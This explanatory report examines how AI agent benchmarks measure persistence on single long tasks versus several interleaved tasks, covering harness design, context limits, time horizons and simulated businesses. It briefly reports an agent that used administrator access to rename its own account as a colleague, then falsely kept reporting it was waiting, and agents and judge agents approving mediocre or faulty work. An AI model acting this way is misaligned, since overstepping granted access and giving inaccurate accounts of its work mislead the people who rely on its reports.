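# Sequential and Concurrent Persistence in AI Agents: What Single-Task Benchmarks Miss

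## Agents, sessions and working memory

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a file editor or a database client and reading the results, until it stops. Suppose a small company gives an agent three tasks in one morning. The agent has traced a login bug to one function and rewritten half of that function. It has started a data job that will run for two hours on a remote server. It has also drafted a quarterly report, leaving a gap for sales figures that a colleague will not have until the afternoon. The agent must come back to each task after doing something else.

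In most agent tests, by contrast, the tester gives the agent one job from a clean start, scores the result, and wipes everything before the next job. Suppose the assistant succeeds 90% of the time on each of the three jobs under those conditions. If the outcomes are independent, it will finish all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but that drop doesn't measure its ability to handle several jobs at once. That depends on whether its success rate on each job stays at 90% when the assistant has the other two to do as well. Researchers use "sequential persistence" to mean carrying one long task through to completion, and "concurrent persistence" to mean keeping several unfinished tasks coherent over the same period.

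### The loop and the harness

The worked example in *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, resembles the login bug. The model first calls a tool to run the project's tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. On the third turn (a turn is one round trip of tool calls and results), it edits the source file and reruns the tests, which all pass. Finally, it writes a reply with no tool call, which ends the loop. A larger repair can take dozens of tool calls, but the cycle is the same.

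This stopping rule suits a bug fix better than it suits the other two jobs. Once the data job is running, the model can keep calling a tool to check whether the job has finished, or it can reply that the job is under way and stop. If it stops, something outside the loop, such as a person, a timer or a notice from the server, has to start it again. The model has the same two options while it waits for the colleague's figures.

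A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies the tools, manages what the model reads and runs the loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code, a programming assistant, as one such harness. Any test of an agent is therefore a test of model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the harness alone can spoil a result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned public logs of failed runs. In 25 of the 58 runs from one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the experiment's script had then printed a final answer that no agent produced.

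Harness choices can also become outdated as models change. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineers built restarts into their harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. They found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the restarts unnecessary.

### What the model has in front of it

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can read at once. For Claude Code it was one million tokens (words or pieces of words) in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026). The window holds the instructions, the conversation, every tool call with its output and every file the model has read, and it does not empty between turns. If the assistant does all three jobs in one conversation, the error messages from the login bug share the window with the server's logs and the draft report. Anthropic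 warns of "context rot", a slight loss of performance as the window fills, which it attributes to attention spread over more text and to old material that distracts from the current task.

A session is one continuous run in which the conversation history, and often files and memory, carry over. It can be much longer than the context window. In Anthropic's hosted service for long tasks, the session is a log of everything that has happened. The service stores this log outside the window, so a fact can be in the session but missing from the model's current input. The harness can fetch parts of the log for the model.

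When the context window is nearly full, compaction replaces most of the history with a summary, and the model continues from that summary without some of the details. Anthropic gives the example of a long debugging session that is automatically summarized, after which the user asks the agent to fix another warning that came up earlier. The summary covers the debugging but may have left out the warning. This is likely because the model cannot predict where the work will go next, and because it writes the summary when its context is longest and its performance worst. In the case of the three jobs, a summary written after an hour on the login bug could describe the bug well but leave out which figures the colleague promised.

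A harness can guard against this by keeping standing instructions in a file that it loads with every request. It can also clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. In a post on long-running applications, Anthropic says that this, unlike compaction, gives the agent a clean slate, but the handover must contain enough of what the last agent knew for the new one to continue the work.

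A third way to save space is the subagent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work, usually in its own context window. The assistant could have a subagent read two hours of server logs and report whether the data job succeeded. Only the subagent's final answer would enter the main conversation, not the logs. The subagent normally starts without the main conversation, so its instructions have to define what counts as success. If the subagent leaves something out of its answer, the main agent has to read the logs itself to find it.

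### What survives a reset

The word "reset" can mean two things. Starting a new session in Claude Code clears the conversation but leaves files and the outside world as they were. A benchmark reset usually clears more. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a typical design, in which each run starts with clean files, conversation and memory. The table compares both kinds of reset with a session that continues. Its first two outcome columns are based on Claude Code.

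| State | Session continues or resumes | New session, same folder | Fresh test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Present, in full or as a summary | Absent from the window, though a saved copy stays on disk | Absent |
| Memory files | Present | Loaded at the start, up to a size limit | Empty |
| Project files | As the agent left them | As the agent left them, but the model must read them again | Original version |
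| Application state (sent messages, databases, jobs on a server) | As the agent left it | As the agent left it | A fresh copy, if the test includes any |

In the second of these outcomes, the half-written function is on disk without the reasoning that led to it. The data job has finished and its output is on the server. The colleague's figures are in the inbox, but nothing in the context window connects them with a report unless the agent put a note in a memory file.

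Application state poses a separate problem because the harness cannot undo changes to it. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before each edit so that a user can undo the edit, but Anthropic says this covers only files, not databases or other remote systems. An agent restored to an earlier point may also repeat what it has already done. Wang and colleagues cite demonstrations in which restored agents sent payments twice. A new session that finds no record of the data job could well start it again.

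### Deciding whether a job is done

A verifier, which many evaluators call a "grader", is the program or judge that decides whether a task was done correctly. It should check the state of the world, not the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login bug, a verifier would run the tests that used to fail and check that the others still pass. For the data job, it might count the rows in the output, and for the report, it would compare the numbers with the colleague's message.

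Agents are poor at verifying their own work. Anthropic found that they tend to praise it confidently even when a human can see it is mediocre. A second agent acting as judge eventually did better, but in early trials it found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. Even a good verifier covers only what its designer thought to check. If the assistant puts the right figures in the report but emails it to the wrong team, a check on the figures won't catch the mistake.

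### Why long tasks fail even alone

A long task can go wrong even when the agent has no other tasks. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended with nothing downloaded. Most of these steps were harmless on their own. The run failed because of how they combined, and because the agent never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

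The usual way to put a number on the risk assumes that a task has *n* necessary steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

P(all *n* steps right) = *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100 this gives about 37%, and success falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be. Setting *pᴴ* equal to a success rate *s* and solving for the length *H* gives

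*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* = 0.99 has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At *p* = 0.999, it has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. Raising the success rate per step by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

Real agents violate both assumptions behind the formula, that *p* is constant and independent from step to step and that errors are never repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers, then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best open model, answering without intermediate reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on single turns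 fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which suggests that the length of the text contributed to the decline. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history, except in models that reason before they answer. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, so little can be inferred about today's agents from the size of the decline, but there is no reason to treat *p* as fixed.

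The second assumption is too harsh, since an agent that reruns its tests can notice a mistake and fix it. How often this happens varies with the model. In the preliminary experiment of *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps. Wang and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate how much repair helps. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps, compared with about six in ten if each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error.

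Their evidence from real logs is less encouraging. In 68 of 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those 68. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often repair succeeds. A language model annotated the runs, and no one checked whether humans agreed with its labels. Still, the results suggest that agents often have the evidence they need but don't use it.

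Under the formula, the data job and the report do not affect the chance of fixing the login bug, because they add no steps to that task. If the agent fixes the bug less often when it also has the other two tasks, then *p* or the chance of repair has fallen, or the agent has failed to return to the bug and finish the fix.

### Sessions that outlast the task

Developers have usually built and tested agents to take a task, finish it and reset, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues observe in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works. They contrast these with agents whose behaviour depends on what they have accumulated, such as a coding assistant that keeps a project's conventions for weeks or a personal assistant that tracks its user's open commitments. An agent that wakes only once a day still belongs to this second group if it acts on what it stored the day before. What these agents store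 includes lists of obligations, permissions and the conditions under which they should act unprompted, as well as memories in the ordinary sense.

ChatGPT can already draw on past conversations, and OpenAI uses a background process to combine many of them into one memory. Chang and colleagues note that a software development session often holds several unfinished tasks. Anthropic advises users to start a new session for each new task, unless the work is related and reading the same files again would be slow and expensive. Under this advice, the company in the example would use three sessions, and a person or another agent would still have to remember that the report is waiting for the colleague.

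## One long task, tasks in series and interleaved tasks

*CORPGEN*, published in February by Microsoft researchers (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes sequential from concurrent persistence. Sequential persistence is an agent's ability to "complete one extended task", while concurrent persistence is its ability to "maintain coherent execution across many interleaved tasks simultaneously". An agent needs concurrent persistence to keep track of a waiting report while fixing a bug. In the paper, the term applies to single runs that last for hours and involve dozens of tasks, each with 10 to 30 or more dependent actions.

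Both questions must be more precise before anyone can test an agent on them. "Simultaneously" could mean that the agent has several tasks on its list, has started several, or has several progressing at the same instant. It is also unclear when two pieces of work count as separate tasks rather than parts of one.

### Four ways to order the work

Two jobs from the small company's morning show the differences. Task A is the data job, in which the agent writes a script (A1), runs it on the server for two hours (A2) and checks the output (A3). Task B is the login bug, in which the agent finds the fault (B1), rewrites the function (B2) and runs the tests (B3).

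| Schedule | Order of work | Most tasks begun but unfinished at once | Returns to an unfinished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long task | A1 A2 A3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks in series | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 1 | 0 |
| Interleaved tasks | A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3 | 2 | 4 |
| Overlapping tasks | A1, then B1 B2 B3 while A2 runs, then A3 | 2 | 1 |

The stages within each task have a fixed order, which leaves the agent 20 ways to do the six stages one after another. In two of these, it finishes one task before starting the other. In the other 18, it leaves at least one task unfinished and returns to it later. These 18 include A1 B1 B2 B3 A2 A3, even though the agent does all of B without a break.

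Under the interleaved schedule in the table, the agent does one thing at a time, so it waits two hours for A2 to finish before it turns to B2. Under the overlapping schedule, it works during those two hours. People also work during such waits. Janssen, Everaert and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of rewards on (sub-)optimal interleaving*, give the example of someone who marks exams while a computer restarts. They use "interleaving" when a person works on one task at a time and has the option of returning to the other. Their wider term, "multitasking", also covers work on several tasks in parallel.

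Their definition requires only that the person has the option to return. The same should hold for agents. An agent that writes the script, starts the data job, fixes the bug and then forgets about the data job never returns to A. Concurrent persistence is meant to capture this kind of failure, but the run would be excluded if interleaving and overlap required an actual return. The definition should therefore depend on whether the agent still had work to do on A.

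Written-out schedules also make it possible to compare runs exactly. Chang and colleagues build each Switch-SWE session around one coding task, A, and interrupt it with four others from the same code repository. Their example for a three-stage task is

A1 B1 C1 D1 E1 A2 B2 C2 D2 E2 A3 A-submit

and the control run is A1 A2 A3 A-submit. Deleting every request that does not belong to A turns the first schedule into the second. They write this condition as

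π_A(S_switch(A)) = S_base(A)

where π_A keeps only the requests for task A. Both runs therefore ask for the same work on A in the same order, and what differs is the work in between. The agent has no say in the order, because a controller hands it one request at a time. Only the final code for A counts towards the score, so an agent could neglect the other four tasks without penalty. The design measures whether one task survives interruption, which is narrower than whether the agent can bring all five to completion.

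### Three meanings of "sequential"

Jaye and colleagues' "sequential persistence" is about one long task, A1 A2 A3. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues), a Meta paper from November 2026, uses "sequential evaluation" to mean giving an agent up to 40 separate tasks in one session, each ended before the next begins, so the schedule is A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 and so on. The paper compares this with "independent evaluation", where every task starts in a fresh session. A model can therefore be good at sequential persistence and still lose accuracy in a sequential evaluation, as one of the paper's three models did.

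Psychologists use "sequential" in another way. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* uses "sequential multitasking" to mean alternating between tasks, as when a writer takes a phone call in the middle of a paper and afterwards can't recall the sentence they were about to write. In all, researchers have applied "sequential" to three of the four schedules in the table.

Other terms for long work don't specify how many tasks are unfinished at once, since two five-minute errands can be interleaved and a single task can take a month of work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats "long-context" as a property of the model (how much text it can take in at a time) and "long-horizon" as a property of the task (how many successive decisions or actions it needs). A "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a set reliability such as 50%.

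Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, come closer by distinguishing a long-horizon task, which has one objective, from a "long-lived setting", which spans many objectives and outlasts each of them. But an assistant in a long-lived setting may never have two tasks in progress, for example if it works for the same team for a year and closes every request before opening the next. *Work Agents* (2026) uses a classification from earlier work that has the same gap. It sorts research on long-horizon agents into reasoning within one context window, continuity across several windows, and experience that builds up across tasks. Even the research across tasks concerns what an agent learns from one task for use in another, which it can do when it works on tasks in series.

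### When tasks are concurrent

A set-up requires concurrent persistence if a single agent system is responsible for two or more goals that are unfinished at the same time, and each goal has its own success condition. The agent can therefore reach one goal and miss another.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AOS-Bench*, a benchmark of how agents handle workloads, put much of this into notation. They write a workload of *n* tasks as

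*W* = ({*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ}, *B*), with *J*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *V*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the instruction for task *i*, *a*ᵢ is the time when the agent system can first read it, and *V*ᵢ is the task's verifier. *B* is the processor and memory budget that all the tasks share. An agent system is a model with its harness, and it may start subagents to do some of the work.

The times *a*ᵢ do not determine the schedule, so a workload can let an agent interleave tasks without requiring it to. Zhu and colleagues release the tasks all at once in "burst" runs and gradually in "stream" runs, but the system can do them in series in either case. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell back to one task at a time in every stream run with 20 tasks.

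A task can be counted as unfinished either from when the agent receives it or only from when the agent begins it. Under the first definition, ten tasks that arrive together are concurrent even if the agent does them in series, because it must remember the ones it has not reached. The second definition fits the phrase "coherent execution" better, because a task in progress has partial results and unwritten reasoning that the agent can lose or mix up with those of another task, whereas the agent can only forget a task it has not begun.

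### Four features that often come together

Jaye and colleagues compare their kind of environment with an ordinary long-horizon benchmark. Theirs has 45 or more tasks instead of one, and takes 500–1,500 total steps instead of 10–20. Dependencies between tasks are common, priorities change often, and tasks may share files, applications and communication channels. If an agent does worse in this environment, any of these differences could be the reason. It helps to separate the number of tasks, switching between unfinished tasks, shared resources, and dependencies between tasks, since each can occur with few or none of the others.

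Tasks can share a setting without sharing any lasting state. *WorkWorlds* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark set in a simulated software company with internal websites, code repositories and simulated coworkers. All its tasks use the same infrastructure, but each one creates or resets its own environment, so an agent can do dozens of them without one affecting another.

Dependencies are easy to confuse with shared resources. Two tasks share a resource if both use the same thing, such as a folder or a processor. One task depends on another if the other's result changes what the first requires or whether it is possible. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had to deal with both when they joined two to four desktop tasks into chains. The order matters because one task may delete a file or shut down a program that another needs. They rejected orders that could not work and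 favoured pairs in which a later task uses a file that an earlier one produces. Froger and colleagues were more cautious with their simulated phone, where messages and calendar entries carry over between tasks. They ordered the tasks so that doing an earlier one correctly never makes a later one impossible, although a mistake still can.

The table shows how the features combine in practice.

| Set-up | Tasks per run | Switching between unfinished tasks | What the tasks share | Dependencies between tasks |
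|---|---|---|---|---|
| Froger and colleagues, coding | Up to 40 | None | Conversation and home folder; the code is reset | None built in |
| Froger and colleagues, phone assistant | Up to 20 | None | Conversation, memory, files, phone applications | Limited by the choice of order |
| Siu and colleagues, one task shown at a time | 2 to 4 | None | Desktop and its files | Some |
| Chang and colleagues, interrupted runs | 5 | Fixed in advance | Conversation; each task has its own copy of the code | None built in |
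| Zhu and colleagues, stream runs | 10 or 20 | Up to the agent | Processors, memory, workspace | None built in |
| Jaye and colleagues, as described | 45 or more | Frequent | Files, applications, communication channels | Common |

An experimenter could isolate the effect of switching by giving the agent the same tasks in the same kind of session, once in series and once interleaved. Chang and colleagues instead compare an interleaved run with task A alone, which also changes the number of tasks and the length of the history. Their separate copies of the code do rule out the explanation that work on one task overwrote the files of another.

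### Lists, projects and shops

An agent given ten unrelated jobs in one prompt is responsible for all ten, each with its own success condition, but it can do them in series and never have more than one in progress. Siu and colleagues ran their chains both one task at a time and with the whole chain in a single prompt. In the single-prompt version, the agent had 75 steps per task and could divide them among the tasks as it liked. It could switch between tasks but didn't need to. The same is true of the Microsoft experiment, which put up to 46 office tasks into one session to test concurrent persistence. A list calls for concurrent persistence in the strict sense once a task on it has to wait, like the report that lacks its sales figures, and the agent does other work in the meantime.

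The number of prompts doesn't indicate the number of tasks either. Dou and colleagues point out that a request to prepare a report and use the same format in future contains two tasks. An agent can do either one well and fail at the other. It finishes the first when it delivers the report, and the second when it has changed something that will govern later reports, such as a stored preference.

A single project can have parts that don't depend on each other. A website might need a login page, a search function and a payment form, and an agent could have all three half-built. Whether this is one task or three depends on how the tester counts success. A reasonable rule is to count the parts as separate tasks if the client would accept one without the rest. A client might accept a working login page on its own, but not one correct page of a tax return.

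*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks, shows how much the scoring method can matter. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit. Agents had particular trouble with tasks that required them to track many items or recover hidden information. The memory demands of one such task can resemble those of a workload, but an all-or-nothing score doesn't show which items the agent lost track of.

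Running a simulated shop raises the same problem. At any moment, the agent has orders in transit, suppliers waiting for replies and customers with complaints. If the tester checks only the final bank balance, all of this work shares one success condition. An agent that forgets a complaint may lose nothing, and good prices can make up for a missed delivery. The simulation then exercises concurrent persistence without measuring it. The tester could measure it by also checking every order and complaint.

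### Several agents

Several agents can also work on one goal at the same time. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that a main agent splits among subagents, with about three subtasks per task (621 in all). The subagents run while the main agent continues its own work. In one task, the agents coordinate restaurant deliveries, and a subagent declines its part of the order. The main agent has to reassign that part without changing the valid routes.

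The subtasks overlap in time, but a run succeeds only if the final result meets all the goals of the overall task. Separate tasks would need a success condition for each goal, so this counts as overlap within one task. This classification isn't clear-cut, because the benchmark also checks the content and format of each subagent's result before the main agent sees it. If those checks counted as verifiers, every delivery would be a task.

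Whether ten agents with one task each need concurrent persistence depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The practical test is whom the user would blame for a forgotten job. If a user opens ten sessions, each agent needs only sequential persistence, and the user has to remember which jobs are waiting and which have failed, as Zhu and colleagues also point out. If the user instead gives all ten jobs to a main agent, which starts ten subagents and reports back on every job, the work inside each subagent can be identical, but the agent system now has to coordinate the jobs. It therefore needs concurrent persistence even if none of its subagents ever has two tasks.

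Separate agents can still interfere with each other if they share files or a database. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control among agents, recommends testing whether an agent can foresee such a conflict, notice it from signs such as a failed write or outdated data, and resolve it by negotiating or backing off. An agent may need these skills even when it has only one goal.

### A user who changes the goal

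InterruptBench, from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), also interrupts unfinished tasks. It splits the request for each of 165 web tasks into an opening message and a later one that adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. By default, the agent receives the later message after taking 60% as many actions as it took in an earlier run on the opening message alone. The two messages together mean the same as the original request, and the verifier checks only whether the agent has met that request.

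When the update added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the update. In one task, a user asks the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then adds partway through that the trip starts at a place called Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route planner's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey.

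InterruptBench gives the agent only one goal from beginning to end, so it does not test concurrent persistence. It rewards the agent for dropping the old starting point after a correction, whereas an agent interrupted by another task must keep the old requirements and return to them later. An agent that always followed its latest instruction and dropped whatever conflicted with it could do well on corrections and still fail to resume any task it had put aside.

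When a user adds a request, it can be unclear whether it belongs to the current task or starts a new one. "Start from Randyland" changes the comparison the user asked for, but "And book me a table near the university" could be a further requirement of the same trip or a new task given before the comparison is finished. If the user would want the booking even without the travel times, it makes sense to give the booking its own verifier, and the agent then has two tasks to manage.

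## How the benchmarks are built and what a fair comparison requires

In most agent benchmarks, the tester resets everything after each task, so it is clear where one task ends and the next begins. Each run has one goal, one budget and one verifier. The agent has no second task to forget, and a failure is fairly easy to trace because nothing left over from another task can have caused it.

### One goal, one budget, one verifier

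*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind with 46 tasks. Each task consists of a written instruction and a container, an isolated computer environment that the tester can reset for every run. The agent works by typing commands into a terminal. Many of the containers hold a deliberately broken project, such as a program meant to detect extreme events in climate data, and the agent has to find and repair the faults. In the original version, it had 90 minutes. A grader then inspected the files, outputs and test results in the container. It gave most of the weight to hidden cases with complications such as renamed fields and missing values, so that an agent could not pass by fitting its code to the visible examples.

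The grader divides each task into subtasks and gives each one a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1. With weights *w*ₖ, the reward for the whole task is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Li and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95 for a pass, so an agent that fully completes three of four equally weighted subtasks and gets 0.4 on the last fails with a score of 0.85. Of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 passed and another 491 scored between 0.05 and 0.95. The subtasks are stages of a single job, and the agent has no other job to return to, so this partial credit is not a score over several tasks.

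*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the current version, has 77 tasks, a three-hour limit and a verifier that records progress every 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra leads with 37 passes (48.1%) and a mean reward of 0.69. The 30-minute records show how much a score depends on the time limit. Across all 15 models, 42% of successful runs reached the pass mark only after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, mainly because it responds slowly. It took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for the fastest model, but needed fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second overall.

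*T1* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, runs the 46 original tasks with a limit of one hour and 60 turns, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the same tasks with a 90-minute limit. If a researcher compared an isolated score from one set-up with a workload score from the other, part of the difference would come from the different time limits.

### Task length in human time

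METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

The procedure has three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, every time as an independent run with a limit on tokens and time. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*. In a simple form, with *h* for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve,

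P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, this gives one half. The same curve also gives horizons for other reliability levels. If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

METR published its latest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information. The update also added much longer tasks to the test. METR needed them because none of the roughly 230 tasks in its earlier set was over 30 hours, as it explained in a note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

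Estimates near the top of that older range were very uncertain. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Equal proportional increases in horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

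These numbers don't measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent much less time. A one-week horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can look after forty one-hour tasks. METR requires each task to be a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

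This is a sensible rule for measuring sequential persistence, and it deliberately leaves out the number of tasks. The reasoning assumes that somebody else divides the work and keeps track of the pieces. When one agent has to do both itself, the time horizon doesn't indicate how well the agent will manage.

### Making a task longer on purpose

METR collects tasks of different lengths, which may also differ in other ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, instead start from a short task and extend it step by step. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete the task, written *H*\*. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an *H*\* of 8, even if an agent takes more actions to do it.

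They extend tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as further permission checks in an operating system or further filters in a database query. The new length is the old length plus the added steps. Breadth extension joins *k* independent tasks into one, which gives

*H*\* = *H*\*₁ + *H*\*₂ + … + *H*\*ₖ + ε

The last term, ε, stands for actions the agent needs only because it has several goals. In one example, a robot arm has to stack cubes and sort spheres, and it checks that the stack is still standing before it moves on to the spheres.

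The two methods can produce tasks of equal length that make different demands. A depth-extended purchase of 24 steps has one goal, while three purchases of eight steps each have the same total length, apart from ε, but three goals. A drop in the score on the three purchases could be due to the number of steps, the number of goals or a verifier that accepts the result only if all three purchases are correct.

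Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend depth extension for operating systems and databases, where the starting state is fixed, and breadth extension for websites and robot tasks. Comparing databases with websites would therefore also mean comparing two ways of lengthening tasks. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models, they found that planning and memory errors made up a growing share of failures as tasks became longer. A language model assigned the causes of failure and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs. This suggests that longer tasks strain some of the abilities a workload needs, but where tasks were lengthened by breadth, it can't separate the effect of extra steps from that of extra goals.

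*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring the pieces of each task as well as the whole. Its tasks link pieces of work in seven simulated business settings, such as logistics and finance, so that later pieces use the results of earlier ones. The paper measures a task's size by the amount of text that passes between a scripted solver and its tools in a successful run, which ranges from about 64,000 to about a million tokens. The average share of local goals that five models completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest.

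Scores for partial and complete success can differ sharply. In the finance setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 85.8% of the local goals in the largest tasks but did not meet all the final requirements in any of them. A benchmark that reported only complete success would have given it zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing. Each of Liu and colleagues' tasks has one overall goal, and the dependencies between its pieces grow with the amount of work, so their results don't show how much performance drops when an agent has several separate tasks.

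### Simulated businesses

A simulated business comes closer to a real workload. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online stores. On any day the agent may have orders to ship, stock on the way from suppliers, returns to deal with, negotiations in progress and a bill due the next morning. Orders not shipped within two days are cancelled automatically. Almost every action uses part of a ten-hour working day, so time spent on one obligation is not available for another. Checking the bank balance takes 10 simulated minutes, and messaging suppliers takes 30.

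The main score is the value of what the business owns at the end of the year, so the gain from a good bargain can again hide the loss from a missed order. Even when a loss is visible, its cause is unclear, because the agent may have forgotten the order, run out of minutes, mixed up two stores or failed to secure the stock. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with by far the most money, about ¥1.43 million on average, although it ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

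Fan and colleagues also report six narrower scores, for negotiation, fraud avoidance, solvency, efficiency, execution and learning. These show much more about an agent than its bank balance does, but they break performance down by skill rather than by obligation, as a test of concurrent persistence must. Such a test would need to compare how reliably the agent ships an order when that order is its only task with how reliably it ships the same order while handling fifty others.

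The demands on memory also vary between models in the simulation. Its harness removes the oldest messages when the history passes 120,000 tokens, but the agent can keep up to 20 notes that are not removed. Over the year, Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four context windows' worth of history and GPT-5.5 lost 28, because they gathered very different amounts of text. A missed order may therefore reflect how much a model reads as well as how many obligations it has.

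Two earlier benchmarks have the same limitation. According to Fan and colleagues, Vending-Bench has an agent run one vending machine for about two thousand messages, and Vending-Bench 2 extends the run to a year and adds dishonest suppliers. Both score the agent by its accumulated balance, although Vending-Bench did reveal agents that lost coherence over time.

A researcher could turn such a simulation into a controlled test. E-Commerce Bench would suit this well because its customers follow a fixed model and fixed rules determine the prices its suppliers accept. The researcher could first give the agent one store with a set list of orders, then give it the same store and orders alongside three other stores, with four times as many minutes in the day. A separate verifier would check each order in the first store both times. Any drop in that store's results would mean the agent had handled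 the same orders less well.

### Choices in a multi-task benchmark

Testing an agent on several tasks at once requires at least five design decisions. For each decision, the table lists a narrower option, a wider option, and the additional cause of failure that the wider option introduces.

| Design choice | Narrower option | Wider option | Further cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | All tasks at the start | Tasks arrive over time | New requests disrupt work in progress |
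| Order | Fixed by the tester | Chosen by the agent | Poor scheduling, or a task never begun |
| Files | A separate copy for each task | A shared workspace | Edits for one task damage another |
| Dependencies | None | Some tasks need results from others | One failure spreads to later tasks |
| Scoring | One target task | Every task | Neglect of a less prominent task |

The narrower options suit studies of what causes a performance loss. Chang and colleagues' Switch-SWE uses them for order, files and scoring, so bad scheduling can't explain a loss on its target task. The wider options suit predictions about office work, where people make new requests before old ones are finished. AOS-Bench, for example, lets tasks arrive gradually and leaves the order to the agent, so a low score is more relevant to an employer but harder to explain.

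The choices also interact. For example, if independent tasks share a folder, a failure in one can still affect another when both save a report under the same filename and one overwrites the other.

A workload can also be scored as passing only if every task in it passes. This may be right when a customer needs everything, as with the parts of a single legal filing, but it is a poor measure of how tasks affect each other.

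### What to expect without interference

Suppose an agent solves each of ten independent tasks 80% of the time when it works on that task alone. If it is exactly as good when it has all ten, the expected number of successes is

10 × 0.8 = 8

and the chance that all ten succeed is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7%

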